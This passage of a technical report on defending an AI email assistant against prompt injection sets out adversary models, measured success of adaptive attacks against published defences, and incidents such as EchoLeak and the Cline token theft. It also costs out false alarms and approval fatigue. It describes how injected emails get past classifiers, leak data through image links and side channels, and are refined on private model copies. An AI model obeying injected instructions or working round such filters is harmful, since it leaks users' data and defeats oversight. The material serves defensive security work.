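Whether the attacker knows the user's task is a separate choice. The attacker in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) can't see the user's prompt. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* tests each injection on many conversation histories because the attacker doesn't know the real one. *AttriGuard*'s stronger attacker knows the exact task. Employees of the example company make much the same requests every morning, so the attacker can probably guess them.

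### Feedback, tries and computing power

An attacker who gets no feedback can't tell whether an email worked. One who learns whether the guard blocked each email can discard the ones that failed. A score is more useful, because it shows whether a change helped even when the guard blocked both versions. An attacker who sees the full output can read why the model refused.

Nasr and colleagues gave their automated attacker both the verdict and the confidence score of each filter they tested. GPT-Red sometimes receives the agent's complete run, and often the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Kurakin and colleagues measured the effect of showing the attacker the target model's written reasoning. With an attacker built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 150 tries per scenario, this lowered the share of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood from 73% to 61%. For the stronger Gemini 4 Argon,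 the share fell from 100% to 92%.

A stranger who emails the assistant sees much less, perhaps only whether a reply comes, but can practise elsewhere. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a report for the security consultancy NCC Group, describes attackers who obtain the same off-the-shelf model, guess its prompt and refine their attacks on a private copy without the victim noticing. If the guard is a commercial product, they may be able to buy that as well.

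The copy also makes many more tries plausible. GCG, a widely used method that optimises an attack with the model's gradients, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a 20-token string, according to Nasr and colleagues. That is 256,000 queries, about five times the example company's daily external mail. Nobody could send that many emails unnoticed, but an attacker with a private copy needs only enough computing time to run the queries. Live tries are also scarce because a victim who notices one may shut out the attacker, which is why *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* counts concealment as part of the attacker's goal.

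The specification should state whether the attacker revises the attack between attempts. Wallace and colleagues compared two attackers with the same number of queries, one making independent attempts and the other learning from each result. The attacker that learned succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The probabilistic guarantee covers how success accumulates over repeated attempts.

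### What the attacker observes

Feedback helps the attacker improve the next email, but it can also leak private data. Noninterference is defined by comparing everything the attacker sees across runs, so the threat model has to list what the attacker can see.

nccdavid describes an application that only ever answers "funny" or "unfunny" to a joke. As with the 1 or 0 in Dongol's example, an injection can make each answer reveal one bit, and by repeating this the attacker can reconstruct the hidden prompt piece by piece. The email assistant could leak in the same way through whether it replies, how quickly it replies, or how long the reply is. An automatic notice that a message "looked suspicious" would tell the attacker the guard's verdict as well.

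A guarantee covers only the observations that the threat model lists as available to the attacker. The paper on CaMeL, a guard that enforces rules outside the model, demonstrates two side channels against CaMeL itself, including one that uses an error triggered by the attacker. The company may leave response times out of scope, but then the guarantee doesn't cover anything they reveal.

### How the model is assumed to behave

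A specification can include the model's measured resistance to injected instructions as part of the protection, or it can assume that the model obeys all of them. nccdavid recommends the second approach, treating the model as a potential threat actor and denying it anything that an attacker shouldn't have. Dongol formalizes the same idea by letting the attacker choose the parser.

The worst-case assumption that the model obeys every injected instruction suits a monitor on tool calls, because the guarantee then holds even if the model changes. It makes no sense for a guard that consists of training the model, because it presumes that the training fails. It also tends to be restrictive, since the company must forbid every action that would be dangerous if the model obeyed an attacker, including many that the real model would handle well.

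A guard can look better than it is if the model it protects doesn't act on injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks tool calls against rules, with a small open model on three groups of tasks. In the office-work group, no attack succeeded with or without the guard. In a run that they examined, the model read the injected instruction and went on answering the user's question. The office-work result therefore doesn't show whether Progent stops attacks, and a more capable model might have acted on the instruction.

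### What to exclude

Every adversary model excludes some attacks. Narisetty and colleagues assume that the attacker can't change the model's weights or the software that enforces the rules, and *Beyond Pattern Matching* excludes attacks on the operator. These limits are sensible for a guard, but attacks outside them exist. NCC Group's report describes poisoned training data and model files that run malicious code when someone loads them. The specification should name another control for each exclusion. For example, the company's login security has to handle stolen employee accounts, because the assistant can't distinguish a thief's request from the employee's.

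Exclusions can also remove an event the company cares about. Narisetty and colleagues study guards that control actions and note that these do not stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary. The distorted summary from the previous section would be out of scope, so the company would have to protect against it separately.

### Evidence that attackers adapt

Whether the attacker adapts to the guard probably affects test results more than any other choice about the adversary. Researchers learned this earlier with image classifiers. They published detectors for pictures altered slightly to fool a classifier, and in 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten of them. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models forgot this lesson and went back to testing defences on fixed lists of old attacks.

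In an October 2025 preprint, later published at USENIX Security 2026, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences using four families of attack. Three were automated: one followed the model's gradients, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, and one searched by mutating earlier attempts. The fourth was a competition with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. The original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

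| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON up to 95% |

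Ten of the twelve results concern prompt injection. The other two are for RPO and Circuit Breakers, which protect against jailbreaks. The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But a low attack success rate on fixed attacks is little evidence that a defence is secure. For MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark to 96% with adaptive ones. On a subset of scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

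He and colleagues found a smaller gap. Taking the most successful attack on each defence, they report that success rates rose by an average of 15.8 percentage points from fixed to adaptive attacks across two small models. Even this rise may be partly due to selection, because they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 cases selected as vulnerable.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest test to the email assistant, a public contest in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to get a simulated email assistant to send an unauthorised message. The organisers explained which defences were in place and reported after each attempt which steps had worked, but they withheld the model's output, the system prompt and the exact name of the email tool. When they later replayed attacks from the contest, MetaSecAlign failed in 32% of cases,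 compared with under 5% on existing benchmarks.

None of the 12 defences Nasr and colleagues tested enforces fixed rules on actions from outside the model, so their results don't apply to guards that do. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on one such guard, Progent. The attack succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. When they rewrote the attack to deceive the model that updates Progent's rules, the rate was 2.6%. They work for a company that builds such guards, and they used one hand-written attack on a weak model. They say the low figure may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence.

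### Stronger attackers and saturated tests

By autumn 2026, people had trouble breaking the best models. Kurakin and colleagues write that human red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, is nearly saturated in Gray Swan's public arena. Recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the arena.

Their own attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which post notes for one another, see the best attempts so far and share 320 tries per scenario. The goals are harmless tool calls, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. Because the calls are harmless, a model can't resist them by recognising harm, so the test isolates whether it follows instructions from the wrong source. For the main experiments, they switched off the guards external to the Gemini models. The table gives the percentage of the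 100 scenarios in which the target model resisted every try.

| Target model | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
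| Kimi K3 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Gemini 4 Argon had no failures when the strongest attacker was a Flash model, but it failed in about a third of the scenarios against a copy of itself with the full budget. The arena result of less than 1% is consistent with this, because the arena used carried-over attacks that were fixed before the new model faced them, while the agents kept revising their attacks against the model they were targeting.

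The test's harmless goals are relevant to security because they resemble the email assistant's situation quite closely. Sending a document to an outside address is ordinary business, and the action itself need not look harmful. The lack of outside guards is a bigger limitation. In a separate comparison on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's guards switched on and succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 tries. That comparison used a different attacker, different goals and a different budget, so we can't attribute the lower rate entirely to the guards.

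Automated attackers have also outperformed people in at least one setting. GPT-Red found working attacks in more scenarios from a 2025 Gray Swan challenge than the human participants did, whereas Nasr and colleagues saw the opposite with their search attack. A description of the adversary that covers only "skilled human attackers" is therefore out of date. It should name the AI model that the attacker may use, and the company should revise the description when a stronger model goes on sale.

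### Whether such an attacker is realistic

*AttriGuard* tests against an attacker who knows everything, but concedes that such an attacker is unlikely in practice. Most of the example company's five daily attacks probably come from people who send the same text to thousands of firms. A guard that stops only those attacks still has some value, and Nasr and colleagues make the same point about filters. Google DeepMind (2025) says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, since no model is completely immune.

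Nasr and colleagues reply that they are testing whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They accept that security can rest on the computation an attack requires, as encryption does, but only if that amount is beyond current technology. A defence that a GPU cluster can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify. The effort per victim can also be far lower than the effort of finding the attack, because an email that works against one customer of a popular assistant may work against others. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that attacks from their email contest, with some adaptation, succeeded in 37% of cases against a simple coding agent.

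The reply is convincing for a rule without exceptions, which shouldn't depend on the attacker's budget. It is less helpful for a guard that works only most of the time, because an attacker with unlimited tries will usually get through. A guarantee of "at most 5%" therefore means nothing until someone states the budget. The practical answer is to describe more than one adversary and state which one each guarantee covers.

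### Two adversary statements for the email assistant

The statements below follow the choices in this section. The opportunist represents ordinary daily attacks, and the specialist represents an attacker who has chosen this company as a target. The numbers are examples that the company would replace with its own.

| Choice | Opportunist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Can write to | Subject, text and attachments of an email | Any number of coordinated emails, attachments that staff save to shared folders, and text that staff paste into requests |
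| Knows | Published attacks, and that the company uses an AI assistant | The guard's code and thresholds, the system prompt, the tools and the usual requests, but no passwords, reset codes or unreleased documents |
| Gets as feedback | Nothing before sending | Verdicts, scores and full output on a private copy, and the assistant's replies when attacking the real system |
| Can spend | 10 emails, written beforehand | 100,000 tries on the copy and 100 live emails, revised after each result, using the strongest AI model on sale |
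| Observes | The text of replies | The text, number, length and timing of replies, and any error or refusal notices |
| Model's behaviour | As measured on the deployed version | Obeys every instruction it reads, for rules on tool calls; as measured under attack, for everything else |

Neither attacker can change the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the guard's software, the model's weights or the lists of who may receive each document. Both statements exclude dishonest employees, stolen accounts and break-ins to the mail server, which the company's access controls and server security have to cover.

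The labels are part of both statements. The software that fetches or receives a passage assigns its label, the model can't change it, and a passage without a label counts as untrusted. The assistant may take instructions only from the system prompt and words an employee typed. Forwarded mail, saved attachments, pasted text and the assistant's own notes on any of these remain untrusted. If the assistant later gains access to the web or starts taking messages from another company's agent, the first row of the table changes and the tests have to start again.

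## Pricing missed attacks and false alarms

A stricter guard usually stops more attacks and also more legitimate mail. To decide how strict it should be, the company needs to measure the cost of both kinds of error in the same unit, and money is the most convenient. False alarms each cost roughly the same, but a missed attack may cost anything from nothing to more than the company can pay.

### The price of each action

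A malicious email does no damage until the assistant acts on it, so the company should price actions instead of emails. The table prices five actions by the harm an attacker could do with them, whether the company could undo that harm, and how many people or tasks it would affect. The prices, like the company's mail volume, are illustrative.

| Action | What an attacker could do with it | Can the company undo it? | Reach | Price of a miss |
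|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search internal documents | Bring confidential text into the context | Yes, by clearing the context | One task | $5 |
| Show an employee a summary | Give a false due date or account number | Yes, until someone acts on it | One employee | $50 |
| Save a note for later tasks | Plant an instruction that returns next week | Yes, once someone finds it | Every task that reads the note | $500 |
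| Send a document to an outside address | Steal the document | No | Everyone the document concerns | $5,000 |
| Write to the whole customer list | Defraud customers in the company's name | No | Every customer | $50,000 |

Each price is the average loss from a missed email that targets the action, including emails that the model ignores. If a stolen document costs the company $100,000 and the model obeys 1 in 20 injected requests for one, a miss costs $5,000. A new model may therefore change every price in the table. The search has a low price only because the last two rows already include the loss from anything that leaves the company afterwards.

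Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a scale that combines these considerations into one number from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. One number is handy for ranking incidents, but separate columns are more useful in a specification because the company can change each one independently. For example, a ten-minute delay on outgoing mail would make some messages reversible, and a limit on recipients would reduce their reach. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by reversibility and impact, and denies, allows or refers them to a person accordingly. According to the paper, coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

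### One payload, many victims

Multiplying the loss assigned to each missed attack by the expected number of misses gives an average loss, which can hide the worst outcome. If an attacker sends the same payload (the injected text) to 10,000 mailboxes that use the same assistant, and each copy has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is 100.

If the mailboxes fail independently, the standard deviation of the number of victims is $\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 10$, so the attacker will almost certainly get between 70 and 130 victims. But the mailboxes run the same model behind the same guard, so the payload may work on all of them or on none. In that case the attacker has a 99% chance of getting no victims and a 1% chance of getting 10,000.

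Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. If $n$ is the number of mailboxes, $p$ the success rate and $\rho$ the correlation between the outcomes in any two mailboxes, the standard deviation of the number of victims is

$$\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]}.$$

With no correlation this gives 10 victims, and with perfect correlation it gives 995. A correlation of only 0.1 already gives 315.

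If every victim costs the same amount, the expected loss is 100 times that amount in all these cases, and a company that cares only about the average can ignore the correlation. But losses often grow faster than the number of victims. The assistant's vendor can help 100 customers recover from a leak, whereas a leak that affects 10,000 at once could bankrupt it.

The 1% figure also holds only if the attacker sends an untested payload. The specialist from the previous section tries payloads on a private copy first and sends one that works. Even without a copy, an attacker who tries 100 different payloads, each with an independent 1% chance of working everywhere, has a 63% chance that at least one will work.

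A little evidence suggests that success depends on the payload. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that resending a single prompt ten times to an open model with 1.5 billion parameters succeeds at least once in 93.6% of cases. This is lower than its estimate without clustering, as expected if some prompts nearly always work and others nearly always fail. The experiment used only this one small model, so it can't supply a value of $\rho$ for 10,000 mailboxes. A specification is safer if it assumes that the payload determines success, and limits the largest loss from one payload as well as the average loss per day.

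### EchoLeak and the Cline incident

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. The attacker sent an employee one email, worded as an ordinary request to a human reader, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email, followed its instructions and put confidential data into the web address of an image. An output filter should have removed the address, but it did not recognise the link format. The employee's software then loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker's server through a Microsoft Teams service that the software trusted.

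Copilot couldn't send email on its own; the data leaked when the software displayed an answer. A price list that covered only Copilot's tools would have missed this leak, so the list has to include everything the surrounding software does with the model's output. In the email assistant's table, showing a summary costs $50, but it would cost as much as sending a document if the employee's mail program loaded images from outside addresses.

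Over 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so an attacker could have used one working email against many of them. Researchers at Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, with no action needed from customers. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), but neither score estimates what a leak would cost a company.

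The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, which OpenAI fixed in August 2025. The data would have left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own network logs might not have recorded the leak. A company that can't see a leak will take longer to respond to it, which should raise the price of a missed attack.

An attack on Cline, an AI coding tool, reached users. Cline used an AI agent to sort issues, such as bug reports, posted on its GitHub page. Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could inject instructions into this agent between 21 December 2025 and 9 February 2026. The agent's workflow shared a build cache with the workflows that published Cline, so an attacker could tamper with the cache and steal the credentials for releasing new versions to millions of developers. Khan says in a statement carried by the AI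 Incident Database that he tested the injection only on a mirror of the project.

Khan published his findings on 9 February, and Cline merged a fix about 30 minutes later, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. On 17 February someone still used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version. According to the summary of Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem* (2026), this version differed from the previous release only in a script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, and Cline replaced it about eight hours later. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites the blog grith.ai's estimate of about 4,000 downloads. According to the blog, the attacker obtained the token through an injected issue title.

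Sorting bug reports is a low-stakes job, so a price for a missed attack based on the job alone would have been a few dollars. But the damage depended on which credentials the agent could reach. One injection led to about 4,000 downloads, and the attacker could have used the same script to install something far more harmful than OpenClaw. The stolen token still worked eight days after Cline's fix on 9 February, so the price of such a miss has to include the cost of replacing every credential the agent could have exposed.

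### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the company buys the filter from the first section, whose 1% false-alarm rate holds up about 500 legitimate emails a day. If it detects 95% of attacks, it also flags $0.95 \times 5 = 4.75$ attacks a day. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{4.75}{4.75 + 499.95} \approx 0.94\%.$$

The cause is the base rate, the share of emails that are attacks. When that share is 1 in 10,000, even a small error rate on legitimate mail produces far more false alarms than real ones. A better detection rate hardly helps, since catching all five attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real to 0.99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 legitimate emails.

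Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. In the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he assumes a small installation that logs a million records and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces that share to 58%, while raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces it to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

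He also considered how operators would react to false alarms. No experiments had tested this for intrusion detection, so he drew on studies of people who supervise power stations, paper mills and similar plants. They suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms are false, and at the example company more than 99% of alarms would be false.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the assumed base rate, so the company should measure its own. If attacks were 1 email in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000, about half of the same filter's alarms would be real. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants.

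### Measured over-blocking

Many injection filters flag harmless text because it contains words common in attacks. To measure this in *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) identified words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts. They had a language model write 339 harmless texts, each containing one to three of these words, and checked them by hand. Every open-source detector they tested on this set, NotInject, had a false-alarm rate above 40%. The texts are deliberately difficult, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary mail, although customers do write sentences like "please ignore my previous order".

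Some newer models flag far fewer of these texts. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard flagged none of them. Granite, the worst of the models compared, flagged 1.77% of those with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. But *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports a 65.2% false-alarm rate on NotInject for a detector trained on two collections of attacks.

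A filter usually gives each text a score and flags it if the score exceeds a threshold. Changing the threshold doesn't necessarily help, because attacks and difficult harmless texts can receive similar scores. In the email-agent paper, their scores overlapped substantially. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that, for three detectors, no threshold achieved both an F1 score (a common summary of detection quality) of at least 0.95 and false alarms on no more than 10% of difficult harmless texts. Even a 10% false-alarm rate is far more than the email assistant could tolerate.

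Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) address the base-rate problem in *PromptShield* by measuring detection at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. When they allowed false alarms on 0.1% of harmless inputs, their own detector caught 65.3% of attacks and Meta's PromptGuard caught 9.4%. At the example company, their detector would produce 50 false alarms a day and catch about three of the five attacks, so 1 alarm in 16 would be real, a large improvement on 1 in 106. However, they trained and tested the detector on different parts of the same benchmark, so the test inputs resembled the training data.

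That resemblance can account for much of a detector's score, as Liu (2026) found in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Liu ran the correct tool calls for tasks in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service for a retailer and an airline. No attacker or language model took part, so every alarm on the tool outputs was false. Liu then added attacks and set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless outputs. The table shows five of the 15 detectors. In the columns on stopped tasks, each detector is at its default threshold, and a task counts as stopped if the detector flags any of the task's tool outputs.

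| Detector | AgentDojo tasks stopped | τ-bench tasks stopped | AgentDojo attacks caught at 1% false alarms | τ-bench attacks caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 80.3% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 20.9% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 17.5% | 67.7% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 1.6% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

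Li and Liu built InjecGuard to reduce false alarms, and PIGuard gave the same scores as InjecGuard on every input Liu scored. PIGuard still flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, including a message confirming a changed password. ProtectAI v2's false-alarm rate was 1.2% on business emails but 30.1% on AgentDojo's tool outputs, so its rate on ordinary text was also a poor guide to its rate on tool outputs. The company therefore has to test a filter on what its assistant reads, including emails, search results and database records.

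Horizon-Labs's 0.0% false-alarm rate in the table comes from only 339 outputs, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 harmless inputs with no false alarms. The example company receives that many emails in a day, but someone would have to check that they contain no attacks.

Liu's benchmarks are simulations, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test on real traffic, using 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. Auto mode uses a classifier to approve or block actions that would otherwise need the user's permission. A fast first stage flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and a slower second stage that re-examined the flagged ones reduced this to 0.4%. The second stage also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what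 the user wanted. None of the 52 was a prompt injection, so the 17% can't serve as a miss rate for attacks.

### Lost tasks, delay and approval fatigue

The cost of a false alarm depends on what happens after it. If a flagged email goes to a queue and an employee releases it within the hour, the company pays for about a minute of work and the sender gets a late answer. At $0.50 each, 500 false alarms a day cost $250 and take up one person's working day. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also counts lost trust in the guard as a harm.

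If the software discards the flagged text instead, the employee may lose the whole task. Long tasks are the most vulnerable, because a single false alarm is enough to stop them. If the filter flags 1% of harmless texts and the errors are independent, a task that involves 20 texts has an 18% chance of failing. When errors cluster in the same tasks, fewer tasks are stopped. AgentDojo's tasks have about 3.5 outputs each, so PIGuard's false-alarm rate of 29.5% per output would stop about 71% of them if errors were independent, but Liu measured 59.8%. A correct detection can also destroy the task, for example when an email contains both a genuine order and an injected passage.

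The loss in completed tasks may be smaller if the agent can work around a block. *WARD* (2026) compares guards for web-browsing agents, including the paper's own, on 802 tasks. The guard with the most false alarms flagged 13.1% of harmless steps and lowered task performance by 7.9%. In auto mode, a blocked agent receives the reason and tries another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry, according to Anthropic. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over.

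A guard that asks a person can flag generously and leave the decision to someone with more knowledge, but this works only as long as that person pays attention. Anthropic (2026) hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

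Anthropic sells auto mode. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because their own files weren't at risk in the test environment. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read a request when it is rare and substantial. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do.

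These figures weaken the case for sending all 505 daily alarms to a reviewer. If the reviewer caught real attacks as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, the filter and reviewer together would catch about 13% of attacks, even though the filter detects 95%. An attacker can make this worse by deliberately sending emails that trigger alarms. Axelsson cites similar advice from 1948 about burglar alarms, which was to strike during working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

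*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes the choice of when to ask for approval as a trade-off between user fatigue and security. The exception it gives is asking only about risky actions, which it says no product had adopted. Auto mode, which Anthropic made the default on several plans in August 2026, comes fairly close. The email assistant could similarly limit its requests to the number an employee can judge carefully. If that is ten a day, the specification should reserve those ten for the actions that could do the most harm.

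### The threshold for blocking

With both errors priced, the company can work out when to block. Let $p$ be the probability that an email is an attack, given everything the guard knows about it. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false positive and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a false negative. Blocking costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, because it is a mistake only if the email is legitimate. Allowing costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

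$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

A filter's score is not usually this probability, because it doesn't take the base rate into account. The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ makes the connection. It is the probability of seeing this evidence in an attack divided by the probability of seeing it in a legitimate email. With a base rate of $\pi$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \Lambda \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}, \qquad \text{so the guard should block when} \qquad \Lambda > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

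At the example company, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is 9,999. Suppose a false block costs $0.50 and a miss costs $5,000 because the attacker steals a document. The threshold for $p$ is then about 0.01%, and the required likelihood ratio is $0.0001 \times 9{,}999 \approx 1$, so the guard should block any email that looks even slightly more like an attack than legitimate mail. If a miss costs $50 because it produces a false summary, the threshold for $p$ is about 1% and the required ratio is about 100.

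An alarm from the filter with 95% detection and 1% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of $0.95/0.01 = 95$, which falls between these two requirements. The table shows what three policies would cost per day if all five attacks aimed at the same action.

| Policy | A miss costs $5,000 | A miss costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | $25,000 | $250 |
| Block what the filter flags | $1,500 | $262 |
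| Block everything | $24,998 | $24,998 |

The filter saves the company $23,500 a day in the first case and costs it $12 a day in the second. The filter, the mail and the attacks are the same in both cases, so a single threshold can't be right for both actions. The required ratio also depends on the cost of a false block. If the delay puts an urgent order at risk and costs $20 instead of $0.50, the ratio for the $5,000 miss rises from 1 to 40.

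A filter on incoming text has to decide before anyone knows which action will follow. The company can avoid this by storing the likelihood ratio with the email and checking it when the assistant requests an action. An email with a ratio of 30 has a 0.3% probability of being an attack. The assistant may summarise it, because the guard blocks summaries only when the ratio reaches 100, but may not send a document in response to it. For a message to the whole customer list, where a missed attack costs $50,000, the guard should block at any ratio above 0.1. An average email has a ratio of 1, so the assistant would need strong evidence that an email is harmless before sending such a message in response. In practice, that action should always need approval.

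The probability should cover everything in the context, because any of it could have caused the action. An email that the filter doesn't flag has about a 1 in 200,000 chance of being an attack. With twenty such emails in one context, the chance that at least one is an attack is about 1 in 10,000, which reaches the threshold for sending a document. Handling each email in a fresh context, which the predicate for leaked documents also requires, keeps this probability down.

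### When the attacker chooses the score

The threshold rule depends on knowing how attacks score. The company can estimate this from past attacks, and the estimate holds for the opportunist, who doesn't adapt. But the specialist can rewrite an email until it scores like ordinary mail. The likelihood ratio computed from past attacks then makes the email look safe, because past attackers wrote differently. EchoLeak's email, for example, got past Microsoft's classifier by reading like a business request.

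The specialist also influences the rule's other inputs. They decide how many attacks to send, which changes the base rate, and they aim at the most damaging action they can reach. Only the false-alarm rate on ordinary mail is outside their influence. Liu makes this point about his own results, where an adaptive attacker would lower every detection rate but leave the false alarms unchanged. The company can therefore measure the harm a filter does more reliably than its benefit.

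The alternative is to choose the guard's setting by its worst case. Let $d$ be a setting, $F(d)$ the number of legitimate emails it blocks, $A$ the set of attacks that the adversary model allows, $M(d,a)$ the expected number of security events under attack $a$, and $H$ the cost of one event. The company chooses $d$ to achieve

$$\min_d \; \max_{a \in A} \; \big[\, C_{FP}\,F(d) + H\,M(d,a) \,\big].$$

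An invented example shows how this differs from using the average. An attacker can write a blunt command, a disguised command, or something close to an ordinary business request. As the text becomes more ordinary, the filter flags it less often, but the model also obeys it less often. An attack succeeds if it passes the filter and the model obeys.

| Payload | Share of past attacks | Model obeys | Passes the lenient filter | Succeeds | Passes the strict filter | Succeeds |
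|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt command | 90% | 40% | 1% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Disguised command | 9% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 4% |
| Business request | 1% | 8% | 98% | 7.8% | 95% | 7.6% |

The strict setting cuts the average success rate of past attacks from 1.3% to 0.6%. An attacker who adapts would use disguised commands against the lenient setting and succeed 10% of the time, then switch to business requests against the strict one and succeed 7.6% of the time. The strict setting therefore removes more than half of the average risk but only about a quarter of the worst-case risk, and it also raises more false alarms. If attempts are independent, at least one of the specialist's 100 live emails will almost certainly succeed under either setting.

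When no filter setting makes the worst case acceptable, the company has to restrict the action itself. Suppose the assistant may send at most three documents a day to outside addresses without approval, and staff review the log every evening. Even an attacker who defeats the filter completely can then steal at most three documents before someone has a chance to notice, a loss of $300,000 at $100,000 each. The limit also holds when failures are correlated, since a payload that works every time still can't exceed it. The drawback is that on busy days an employee has to approve each legitimate document after the third.

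The worst-case rule does not account for how likely the specialist is to appear, so a company that applied it everywhere would spend resources defending low-stakes actions against an attacker who may never come. It makes more sense to use each rule for the adversary it fits. The company can set the thresholds for summaries and searches by average cost against the opportunist, and choose limits on documents and bulk mail that keep the specialist's largest possible gain below a loss the company could survive.

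## Deterministic guarantees: what can be promised and on what assumptions

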